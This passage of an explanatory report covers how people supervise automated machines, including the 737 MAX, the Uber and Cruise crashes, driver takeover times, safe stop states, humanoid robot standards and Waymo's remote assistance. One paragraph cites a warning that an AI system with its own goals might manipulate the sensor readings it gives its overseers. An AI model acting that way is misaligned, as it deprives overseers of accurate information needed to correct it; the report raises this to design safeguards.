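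Delays cause trouble even when the information is correct. Barrett and colleagues point out that if feedback arrives too fast for a person to react, the person has to act on predictions, which may be poor for a complex AI system. A system can also produce a dangerous outcome when every component works as designed. The sunlit thermometer, for example, needs to be moved, since replacing parts won't help.

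Barrett and colleagues study a simple arrangement in which people control a process that contains an AI. Describing the 737 MAX takes two control loops, one in which MCAS controls the plane and another in which the crew supervises both MCAS and the plane. Barrett and colleagues don't claim that their method finds every hazard or beats other methods. It is useful here mainly because it distinguishes a faulty sensor from a faulty assumption about sensors, which will remain after a mechanic replaces the sensor.

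### Choosing where to look

A wall thermometer measures the air wherever its installer put it. Other machines can turn a camera, move to a better position or send out a radar pulse, which engineers call active sensing. Tummala and Hartmann (2026), in *Active sensing as control over sensory acquisition*, argue that the term covers three forms of control:

- Mechanistic control physically shapes what reaches the sensor, by moving it or by sending out a signal and detecting what comes back.
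- Strategic control uses earlier readings to adjust the next ones, or to decide which signals get the most processing.
- Agentic control is the choice of how to sense at all, including when, where and by what method.

A program that chooses its readings well gets more information from the same number of them. If one of eight rooms has an open window, checking the rooms one at a time can take seven readings. A program that can draw air from any group of rooms past one sensor can halve the possibilities with each reading and find the window in three. The supervisor with the alarm light, by contrast, gets the answer to only one question, which somebody else chose.

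Whoever chooses the readings also affects what other people can find out later. A heating program that samples only the rooms it predicts will be cold may never detect a cold room it failed to predict, and its log won't show one. The caretaker can reduce this risk by reserving some readings for random checks. With ten rooms and one random reading an hour, there is a 92 percent chance of checking any particular room within a day.

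One party can hold authority over sensing while another carries it out. The two can also share authority, as in one of Tummala and Hartmann's examples, where a person chooses a location to inspect and a drone works out how to fly there and look. A person and a machine can also take turns, as when a robot explores by itself until it reaches difficult ground and then hands over to an operator. Someone who steers a robot remotely can keep the authority and delegate only the movements. A program can also make all the decisions while a person does all the physical work, as when a caretaker carries a thermometer along a route the program chose.

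This separation can affect how well people perceive. Tummala and Hartmann cite an experiment in which participants identified shapes by touch. They did better when they chose the movements and an experimenter moved their hand than when the experimenter chose the path and they moved their own hand. But in another experiment, people followed a maze by touch less well when they chose the route themselves. These small perceptual tasks are very different from supervising a factory, and they don't support a general rule that people should direct every sensor. Sharing control with a machine can reduce the user's work and improve the result, but it can fail if the machine does something the user didn't intend or returns too little information. An operator with full authority over a robot's movements may still choose the wrong one if they can see its grip but can't feel the object slipping.

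### When sensors help people supervise

Sensors can also increase human control, and the 737 MAX investigations depended on them. Six days after the Lion Air crash, Indonesian investigators shared their first analysis of the flight recorder with the FAA. It showed the abnormal sensor data and stabiliser movements, and three days later the FAA ordered crews to follow a revised emergency procedure. After the Ethiopian crash, the FAA compared satellite tracking data and wreckage with the Lion Air recording, found a potential link and grounded the 737 MAX three days after the accident. With only eyewitness accounts, the FAA would probably have taken much longer to connect two crashes on different continents.

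Before its final flight, the Lion Air plane's recorder already contained the previous flight's bad readings and unexpected stabiliser movements, but this evidence did not help anyone in time. A recording improves supervision only if somebody examines it before the next decision that depends on it and has the authority to act on the result. For a plane, that person could be a mechanic who can keep it on the ground.

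An extra sensor is most useful if it doesn't share the fault it is supposed to reveal. The right vane on the Lion Air flight met this condition because the repair shop's mistake had affected only the left one. The controller's radar also gave the crew a speed that didn't depend on the left vane, but neither source showed the pilots the cause. The difference between the vanes would have been a better clue than either reading alone, but the pilots needed a display designed to show it.

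More alarms can make diagnosis harder. Even an accurate alarm can give mostly false warnings when faults are rare. If a fault occurs in one hour out of 1,000, an alarm that detects 99 percent of faults and goes off wrongly in 1 percent of fault-free hours will produce about ten false warnings for every true one, and people will learn to ignore it. Several true warnings can also confuse people if they all come from one failure, as on Flight 610. Designers can help by grouping such warnings, showing the readings behind them and testing whether operators can find the cause.

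People also need an effective way to act on the information they receive. The redesigned 737 MAX has a light that shows when MCAS is off, and the FAA approved it without giving the crew a task because the software has already stopped. A heating system might similarly have a valve that returns to a safe setting by itself after a fault, with an alarm that prompts the caretaker to arrange a repair. That alarm can wait until morning. If the caretaker has to prevent the harm, the alarm must sound early enough for them to wake up, find the fault and reach the valve.

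Finally, sensor readings, like logs, are poor evidence about a machine that can alter them. Barrett and colleagues warn that an AI system with goals of its own might manipulate the information it gives its overseers. In the heating system, a second thermometer wired directly to the caretaker's panel would guard against this, as long as the program could not alter that thermometer's readings or choose which ones the caretaker saw.

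## Why moving machines leave people less time and are harder to stop

A caretaker who hears that the boiler has failed usually has hours to act before the pipes freeze, but may have less than a second if the mobile heater is rolling toward somebody in the corridor. Movement also complicates stopping, because the machine may stop in a dangerous place.

The distance a vehicle covers before it comes to rest has two parts:

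stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

A car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) that brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 16 m to stop once braking begins, whether a person or a machine applies the brakes. A person who takes 2.5 seconds to react travels 37.5 m before braking, so the car stops after about 54 m. A machine that takes 0.2 seconds travels 3 m before braking, so the car stops after about 19 m. If a child steps out 30 m ahead, the machine stops the car about 11 m short of the child, while the person hits the child at full speed before starting to brake.

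Doubling the speed doubles the reaction distance and quadruples the braking distance, so the totals rise to 139 m for the person and 70 m for the machine. Faster reactions therefore shorten the stopping distance most, proportionally, for slow machines. A warehouse robot moving at 1.5 m/s and braking at 2 m/s² needs less than 0.6 m to brake. If it depends on a supervisor who presses a stop button after 2.5 seconds, it rolls 3.75 m before braking begins.

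These calculations count time from when the hazard appears, as if the person or machine recognised it immediately. Recognition often takes longer than the reaction itself.

### How quickly drivers take over

Many cars can steer and brake by themselves for long stretches but need the driver to take over in situations they can't handle. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how long drivers take to do this. The studies had 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. Timing began when the car gave an alert or a hazard appeared, and ended when the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average over 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds, in which a car moving at 15 m/s travels about 41 m.

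Drivers' average response times in individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had little reason to hurry. Drivers averaged 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent ones. Some of the variation therefore comes from drivers choosing to respond more slowly than they could.

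The next table shows differences between conditions within the same study. These are better evidence of cause than differences between studies. The last column converts each difference into distance travelled at 15 m/s.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time | Change in distance |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a device, compared with not | +1.33 s | +20 m |
| Eyes closed, compared with alert and unoccupied | +1.19 s | +18 m |
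| Long time allowed, compared with short | +1.35 s | +20 m |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s | −15 m |
| Alert from the car, compared with none | −0.58 s | −9 m |
| Alert by sound, compared with a visual alert only | −1.41 s | −21 m |

The results for closed eyes and for sound are each based on five or fewer studies. Another review, *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, covered 51 studies and found a much larger benefit from alerts, which cut takeover times by about 65 percent. It also found that people responded faster in heavier traffic, whereas Zhang and colleagues found them about half a second slower with traffic than without. Both reviews support alerts, but neither gives a figure for the effect of traffic that a designer could safely use.

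An average takeover time can also be misleading, because the slowest drivers matter most. If nine people take over in 2.2 seconds and a tenth needs 7.4, the average is 2.72 seconds, but three seconds' warning is still too short for the tenth. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that collisions are outliers of this kind. They add that the studies measured how soon people took over, not how well they then drove.

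Zhang and colleagues discuss one earlier review that judged less than seven seconds' notice too little for a fully distracted driver, and another that suggested ten seconds as adequate. At motorway speeds of about 30 m/s, a car travels 210 m in seven seconds. The test car in the next example had a laser scanner that reached a little over 100 m and radar that reached 180 m. Even with perfect software, a car like that could not give a distracted motorway driver seven seconds' notice of an obstacle, because its sensors could not detect the obstacle from 210 m away.

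### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A trained operator sat in the driver's seat. The official investigation, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructed the last six seconds before the impact from the car's data and a camera that faced the operator. The car was travelling at about 45 mph, or 20 m/s.

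| Seconds before impact | What the software registered or did | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, standing still | Looking down |
| 4.2 | A vehicle, standing still | Looking down |
| 3.9 | A vehicle travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | Looking down |
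| 2.6 | A bicycle, standing still | Looking down |
| 2.5 | A bicycle travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | An unknown object partly in the way; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | A bicycle directly ahead; begins a one-second delay before acting | Looks up at about 1.0 |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts to plan a gradual slowdown | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | Automatic control ends | Turns the wheel |

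The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away. But each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been, and it treated newly detected unknown objects as stationary. It also wasn't designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. As a result, although she was walking steadily across the road, the software registered her as a series of new objects and didn't calculate that any of them was heading for the car until the last second and a half.

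Uber's engineers added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. Whenever avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², the software waited one second, during which it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the car still could not avoid a collision within the braking limit, the software only slowed it gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

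The car hit the woman at 39 mph. Based on its recorded speeds, it was about 22 m from the point of impact when the delay started. Braking at 7 m/s² from that moment would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 17 mph, ignoring the time brakes take to build up force. The software's limit on how abruptly it could brake would have made the reduction smaller, but even a small reduction can matter to a pedestrian.

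Volvo had built the car with a separate emergency braking system. Uber had set it to switch off during automatic driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system active, assuming ideal sensors. The car missed the woman in 17 of 20 simulations, which varied her movements, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

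All this left the operator as the main safeguard. The NTSB calculated that a driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of coming out of the preceding curve, or within 3.5 seconds of the radar's first detection. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. In experiments with urgent takeovers, drivers took 2.25 seconds on average, which is within the 3.5-second limit but not the 1.9-second one. However, Uber's operators were supposed to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot over the brake, which most drivers in experiments do not do. The NTSB's conclusion is well supported for reducing the crash's severity and somewhat less certain for avoiding it.

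### Why people stop watching

The operator was streaming a television programme on a phone and looked down toward it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. On an earlier lap, one glance on the same stretch of road lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car at 45 mph to cover more than half a kilometre. The NTSB said the probable cause of the crash was the operator's distraction, but it also called the distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which is poor monitoring of a system that rarely fails.

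Such a system gives its supervisor very little reason to keep looking. The operator had completed this route 73 times in automatic mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. Someone who looks away a third of the time will be looking away at the start of roughly one emergency in three. But if emergencies are months apart, nearly every glance at the phone has no consequences, and the habit grows. In research the NTSB reviewed, people detected failures less well when failures were rare, so improving the software can make its supervisor worse at noticing when it fails.

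A driver has to keep predicting where everything on the road will be a moment later. Besides getting bored, the supervisor of a self-driving car can let those predictions lapse, and must then rebuild them after an alert while the car keeps moving. People take over faster the second time, which suggests that recent practice helps. It also suggests that laboratory results are optimistic, because a volunteer in a simulator expects something to happen within the hour, while an operator on a 74th lap probably does not.

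Uber could have done more to counter this. It had cameras that filmed operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Five months before the crash, it had also cut the number of people in each car from two to one, leaving the remaining operator to note events on a tablet as well. The NTSB listed weak oversight and the failure to manage complacency among the contributing causes. After the crash, Uber put the second person back and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds. It also changed the software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it and to brake hard even when braking could only reduce an impact. Over time, it also removed the delay before the software acted.

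A chime can keep operators looking at the road, but it can't keep them paying attention. Emergency braking works even when they are doing neither, and it takes over the task at which people are slowest. Operators then have more time for things the software does not recognise as emergencies.

### When "off" is not a safe state

A person who distrusts a bench drill can unplug it. The bit spins down, and the drill stays on the bench. Engineers call this a safe state, meaning a condition that a machine can enter and stay in without causing harm. Being off is a safe state for the drill almost regardless of when or why someone turns it off.

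Some moving machines have to keep working for a while in order to stop safely, and somebody has to trust them for that long. A car that switches off in the fast lane becomes an obstacle, and stopping on a railway crossing is even more dangerous. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air. The redesigned 737 MAX could safely switch off one piece of software because the pilots kept flying and the rest of the aircraft kept working. A two-legged robot uses its motors continuously to stay upright, so cutting the power makes it fall on whatever is beside it.

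Machine designers distinguish three categories of stop. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately. A category 1 stop keeps the motors powered while the machine slows down, then cuts the power once it has halted. A category 2 stop leaves the power on after the machine has halted. International standards require an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1, because a machine with live motors could start again.

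A category 0 stop makes a balancing robot fall, and a category 2 stop keeps it standing only as long as its software and battery work. A category 1 stop can avoid a fall if the robot uses its last powered seconds to reach a posture it can hold without power. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* lists a category 1 stop and an emergency-stop button among the safety features added to Digit, a two-legged warehouse robot.

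According to *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026), Agility's newer Digit 5 monitors its surroundings for people and then moves out of the way, stands still or sits down, depending on what kind of human presence it detects. Sitting lowers the robot's centre of mass, which makes toppling much less likely and reduces the energy of a fall. A 60 kg robot with its centre of mass one metre above the floor can release about 590 joules if it topples, and lowering the centre of mass to half a metre halves that. But sitting down takes time and needs working legs, so it is a response to somebody approaching and offers little protection if a leg fails without warning.

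For automated vehicles, the corresponding idea is the minimal risk condition. A 2018 Arizona executive order, quoted in the NTSB report, describes it as a mode in which a driverless vehicle "achieves a reasonably safe state", for example by coming to a complete stop, when its driving system fails. Developers testing vehicles with nobody inside had to state that their vehicles could do this, but the order did not require the statement for cars with an operator, such as Uber's. The definition does not specify what counts as reasonably safe. Stopping in place can block a fire engine, while pulling over requires the vehicle to drive a little further after something has gone wrong.

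### The 2023 Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked but hit her too, and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

According to Cruise's recall notice, the taxi's software wrongly classified the impact as a collision from the side, so the taxi pulled over to clear the lane. Pulling over was meant to be the safe choice after a collision, and it often is after a minor scrape in a busy lane. It would have been reasonable here if the taxi had been hit from the side.

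Uber's engineers limited their car's automatic braking because they feared it would brake unnecessarily. Cruise's engineers programmed their taxi to move out of traffic so that it wouldn't block the road. Both rules prevent a common nuisance, but each caused or worsened a rare disaster when the software misjudged the situation. Engineers who choose a safe state therefore rely on the software to identify what has happened, and it must do so just after an accident, when its information about the surroundings may be least accurate.

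A human driver who felt a person hit the car would probably have stopped and got out to look. The taxi had nobody aboard to do this, and it moved before anyone elsewhere could have assessed the scene. Three weeks after the crash, California suspended Cruise's permits to operate driverless cars. In November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change their software so that they would stay put after a similar crash. This makes dragging less likely but blocks lanes more often. Staying put is the better default whenever the machine is unsure whether somebody is underneath, because a person can still decide to move the car later, but nobody can undo an injury.

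### Fences and what replaces them

For decades, people controlled dangerous robots mainly by keeping away from them. An industrial arm bolted to the floor can reach only a limited area, so a fence around that area protects everyone outside it, whatever the program does. If opening the gate also cuts the power, anyone who walks in stops the arm. Neither safeguard requires anyone to react quickly or understand the software.

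The protection ends when somebody has to go inside while the machine is running. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) begins with an accident at a Ford factory in Michigan on 25 January 1979, where robots fetched parts from shelves. When the automated inventory system developed a problem, a worker named Robert Williams climbed into the storage area to get parts by hand, and a robot arm struck and killed him. He is usually described as the first person killed by a robot.

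The danger area around a mobile robot moves with it, so designers have to replace the fence with a minimum distance that the robot maintains itself. They can calculate this distance by adding the person's movement to the stopping formula. Suppose somebody walks at 1.6 m/s toward the warehouse robot from the earlier example. The robot needs 0.2 seconds to react and 0.75 seconds to brake. In that time it covers 0.9 m and the person covers 1.5 m, so it must begin to respond when they are at least 2.4 m apart. If the robot relied instead on a supervisor who took 2.5 seconds to press the stop button, the distance would have to be 9.5 m, which is more than the width of many aisles. Without a fence, a person can still set the distance or order a general stop, but only the machine can react quickly enough to maintain the distance.

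An alternative is to limit a robot's speed and force so that contact is harmless. Sirris, a Belgian technology centre, notes that ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, has covered collaborative operation with people since 2011. Force limits suit a light arm on a fixed base but help less with a balancing robot, because limiting its motors does not reduce its weight if it falls over.

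Agility's executives distinguish collaborative safety from cooperative safety. In Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion*, Melonee Wise of Agility described collaborative safety as letting a person and a robot touch the same object at once. Cooperative safety, the aim for Digit 5, means working close to people without a barrier. Wise said at the time that "zero" humanoid robots were cooperatively safe. Earlier Digits had to work behind barriers, and Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that Agility designed Digit 5 to work without them. The new model predicts the movements of people nearby, and it gives visual and sound signals before it moves so that they can predict its movements too.

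The evidence that Agility's newer robot is safe comes mostly from Agility. The company's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours in customers' facilities, but barriers kept people away from the earlier models, so those hours provide little evidence about what happens without barriers. Even 65,000 hours without barriers or injuries would be compatible with about one injury every 22,000 hours, or one in eleven years of full-time work beside a robot. (The usual 95 percent upper limit on the injury rate is three divided by the number of hours.) Claims Journal reports that humanoids with legs remain less predictable and riskier near people than similar machines on wheels.

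There is also commercial pressure to shorten the distance. If somebody passes a robot every two minutes and each interruption lasts 20 seconds, the robot loses a sixth of its working time. Its owner then has a reason to want a smaller danger area or a slower trigger, much as Uber's engineers had a reason to want the one-second delay. A fence has no such setting, although a worker in a hurry can wedge its gate open.

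Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to work outside cages within 18 months. The article cites Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit, who thinks humanoids are about a decade behind self-driving cars in collecting data on failures and learning from it. iMerit sells services for this work, but the comparison is a fair warning because self-driving cars already had a great deal of such data when the Cruise taxi misread its crash.

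### Safety standards for humanoids

No finished international safety standard covers humanoid robots in factories. BSI, the British standards body, explains the gaps in existing standards in its published proposal for a new one. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that balance actively. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 covers robots that provide personal care and other services, but not in industrial settings.

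ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is meant to fill this gap. It applies to legged or wheeled robots that keep their balance by active control. In June 2026 it was a committee draft, which experts were still revising and which would normally go to a wider vote by national standards bodies later. The German institute DIN records that work on a European version began in January 2026. That version leaves out several hazards, including extreme climates, explosive atmospheres and loads such as molten metal.

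Even when finished, ISO 25785-1 will not cover robots in homes, because its scope is limited to industrial environments. A related ISO working draft, for industrial mobile robots that do not actively balance, defines an industrial environment as a workplace that the public cannot freely enter. Public access matters because distance control relies partly on the people nearby. An employer can train warehouse staff to recognise a robot's signals and keep out of its path, but no one can train everyone a home robot might encounter, such as toddlers.

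Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft government guideline, open for comment until 23 September, that aims for at least 100 key standards by 2028. The standards would cover testing, safety, ethics, the grading of robots' capabilities and a unique identifier for each robot. The government also wants the country to be able to deploy humanoids at a scale of 10,000 units by the end of 2026, so under its own timetable, many robots will be at work before the standards are complete.

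Research has a similar imbalance. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and coping with falls, while fewer dealt with cybersecurity or standards. If only software keeps a robot at a safe distance from people, an intruder who changes that software can remove the protection.

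### The EU Machinery Regulation

From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation will specify what control people must have over autonomous mobile machinery, such as warehouse robots and driverless tractors. The regulation, adopted in 2023, replaces a 2006 directive. It does not cover ordinary cars, which have their own approval rules.

Where relevant, such a machine must have a supervisory function that sends information to a remote supervisor. This information must give them a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and movement, and warn of present or impending dangers that need intervention. The supervisor must be able to stop and restart the machine remotely, or bring it to a safe position and a safe state. The function must allow no other actions, and must allow these only when the supervisor can see the area where the machine moves, either directly or through equipment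 such as cameras. The machine must not be able to operate unless the supervisory function is active.

The regulation separately requires the machine either to work in an enclosed area with guards or other protective devices, or to detect people, animals and obstacles that it could endanger. It does not expect the supervisor to prevent collisions by reacting quickly, which is sensible because people need seconds to take over and a warehouse robot can cross its safety distance in less than two seconds. The supervisor's role is to notice slower problems, such as a robot that keeps blocking a fire door, and to decide whether the machine should start again after a stop.

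Supervisors could still become as inattentive as the operator in Tempe. Required warnings help only with dangers the machine detects, and the software in Tempe did not register an emergency until 1.2 seconds before the impact. The machine must also shut down when its supervision function is inactive, but that function can be active while the person at the screen is not paying attention.

A company that follows an officially recognised European standard can presume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Until ISO 25785-1 or a similar standard gains that status, companies selling balancing humanoids in Europe must show by other means that their machines stop safely. The new duties apply only to machines placed on the market from 20 January 2027, so a warehouse may run older robots without a supervisory function beside new ones that cannot operate without it.

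## Supervising mobile machines from a distance

The EU's Machinery Regulation does not let remote supervisors drive machines. Companies that run driverless cars in the United States have mostly had to decide for themselves how much remote workers may do and how many cars each one oversees. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, is the best documented case. In February 2026 it had about 70 people on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per person, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026).

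### Driving a car and advising it

In teleoperation, a person steers a machine directly from a distance, watching through its cameras and making the final decision on each movement. In remote assistance, a distant person gives the machine information or advice, but the machine's software keeps control of its movements and can reject the advice or wait for a better moment to follow it.

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies which of these they used. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, allows only advice. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, explains that Aurora's specialists can suggest how to deal with an unusual road closure, but a truck acts on a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. Aurora adds that because its trucks accept no remote commands to steer, brake or accelerate, an intruder can't drive them remotely.

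The next table combines the seven letters with the follow-up answers in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the inquiry report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office.

| Company | Can distant staff move the vehicle directly? | One-way delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | No | 100 to 140, at worst 500 |
| Motional | No | 300 from car to person, 80 back |
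| Nuro | No | 200 |
| Tesla | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Only to nudge a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph | 150 from American centres, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | No | At worst 333 |

Tesla's letter describes direct control as a last resort that lets staff move a badly placed car without waiting for somebody to travel to it. The person can take over only when the car is stationary and its software has granted access and checked the quality of the connection. Waymo's more limited tool moves a car only a short distance at fixed steering angles, and by February nobody had used it outside training.

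Latency, the delay between sending a signal and its arrival, matters much more for remote driving than for remote advice. A remote driver sees the road late, and their commands reach the car late. With a delay of 250 milliseconds each way, a car at 15 m/s travels an extra 7.5 m before it responds. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, it travels about an extra 2.2 m.

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no research that sets a limit for remote assistance. The office criticises Waymo for using staff in the Philippines, whose connections are slower. Waymo replies in its letter that its agents take seconds to answer a request in any case. An extra tenth of a second adds little to that. The criticism is stronger for the worst delays, because Waymo's letter gives only medians.

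About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences, which Markey's office considers inadequate for advising cars on American roads. Waymo replies that it trains them in local road rules and keeps the most complex work, such as dealing with collisions and the police, for a team in the United States.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would disregard dangerous advice. His office doubts this because of an incident in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026. The NTSB's federal investigators describe it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus. An empty Waymo car coming the other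 way stopped before any other vehicle and sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"

An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so the car did no worse than the drivers around it. It would have done better if the agent had answered correctly or not at all.

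A car can reject some advice based on its own sensor data. In one of Waymo's examples, a car delays taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to cross it. The car in Austin was less able to check the agent's answer, because it had sent the question to resolve its own uncertainty. Its software formally made the final decision, but in practice the agent's answer determined it.

How much the software should have relied on the agent's answer depends on how uncertain it was beforehand. Suppose agents answer such questions wrongly 1 percent of the time. If the software initially puts the chance of active signals at 50 percent, a "No" should lower it to 1 percent. If the initial estimate is 95 percent, a "No" should lower it only to 16 percent, and the car should stay where it is. Waymo has not published the real figures, so nobody outside the investigation can say which case Austin resembled.

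The agent's location rules out overseas staffing as an explanation. A slow connection is also unlikely to be the cause, because the car was standing still and the bus kept its stop arms out. The NTSB's account is preliminary, and the agency has not determined the cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months. A month before the incident, Waymo had told regulators that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles for a software update meant to stop them from passing school buses.

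### How many machines one person can supervise

Robotics researchers call the number of machines that one person can look after fan-out. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich developed the idea in the early 2000s, and its usual formula is:

machines per person = (time a machine runs unaided ÷ time each intervention takes) + 1

A robot that runs for two minutes and then needs one minute of help leaves its supervisor two minutes to help two others, so one person can supervise three robots, a fan-out of three. If each intervention takes 30 seconds, one person can look after 43 cars only if each car runs unaided for an average of 42 × 30 seconds, or 21 minutes. The intervention includes the time the person needs to understand the scene, and if that raises the total to a minute, each car must run unaided for an average of 42 minutes.

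The figure of 43 cars per agent is an upper bound, because some of the 3,000 cars are always charging or parked. Waymo's cars drive more than four million miles a week. If they average 15 mph, about 1,600 are typically on the road at a time, or 23 per agent, and each would need to run unaided for only 11 minutes between requests. The formula also assumes that agents never pause. For agents to be free a fifth of the time with all 3,000 cars on the road, each car would have to run for about 26 minutes between requests, up from 21.

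Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* argues that the ratio disproves the suspicion that such cars are remote-controlled. It does, since nobody can steer 43 cars, or even 23, at once, but it doesn't show how often the cars need help. Every company refused to tell Markey how often its staff intervene, which the formula requires. Waymo says in its letter that requests per mile have fallen and that its cars resolve the vast majority of them before an agent answers. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and make up about 6 percent now. This suggests that its cars have become better at avoiding obstacles, but it doesn't show whether the total number of interactions has fallen.

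Waymo's fleet has grown since February. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that two recalls in November 2026 each covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. With 70 agents, each agent would have 64 vehicles, and the cars would need to run unaided for more than half an hour. Waymo has probably hired more agents, but it has declined to give San Francisco officials a number.

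### The San Francisco power cut

Average workload is a poor guide to how long machines wait when many need help at once. If 300 cars each send one request over an hour and each request takes 30 seconds, 70 agents spend less than 4 percent of their time answering them. If all 300 requests arrive together, the agents need five rounds, or two and a half minutes, to answer them. The last 20 cars wait two minutes before anyone looks at their requests.

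On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in requests created a backlog.

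According to Waymo's (2026) filing with California's utilities regulator, traffic lights began to fail around noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for help rose well above their usual number, and agents took longer to answer. Some cars waited at dark junctions until an agent replied, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to depots.

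During the outage, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. To keep up, 70 agents serving San Francisco alone would have needed each car to drive for almost five and a half minutes between requests, which is hard when most of the traffic lights ahead are out. The true load is unknown because the cars were not all there at the same time and the agents also served other cities.

Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area, including some that had nothing to do with dark signals, such as waiting in a traffic jam. Some reports wrongly described these as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, though there were only 829 cars. More than 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In the other cases, people had to retrieve the car, and first responders moved two of the cars.

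According to the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Waymo told city officials that the surge in requests had also slowed its hotline, so people outside the cars could not intervene quickly when they most needed to.

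Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and that the problem was "operational management". Stanford CIS, a law school centre that studies technology, points out that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. A car that an agent has cleared still can't move if the car in front of it is waiting, so the order in which agents answer the cars matters as well as how many they answer. The fan-out formula leaves this out because it treats each machine as independent.

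Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dead signals. Its staff can also mark a whole region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. Staff then make one decision about the region instead of hundreds about individual junctions. This should work much better in a power cut, but it also means that at most of the dark junctions, no person checks whether a car is right to cross.

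### What has to stay on board

Some tasks cannot wait even for an agent who is free. A two-legged robot that leans slightly will lean further unless something corrects it, so by Touchette and Lloyd's limit its controller needs a steady supply of new information. In 2004, Girish Nair and Robin Evans, and separately Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter, published general results on controlling unstable systems over a limited link, which engineers call the data-rate theorem. For a system with one unstable motion, it gives:

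bits per second ≥ 1 / doubling time in seconds

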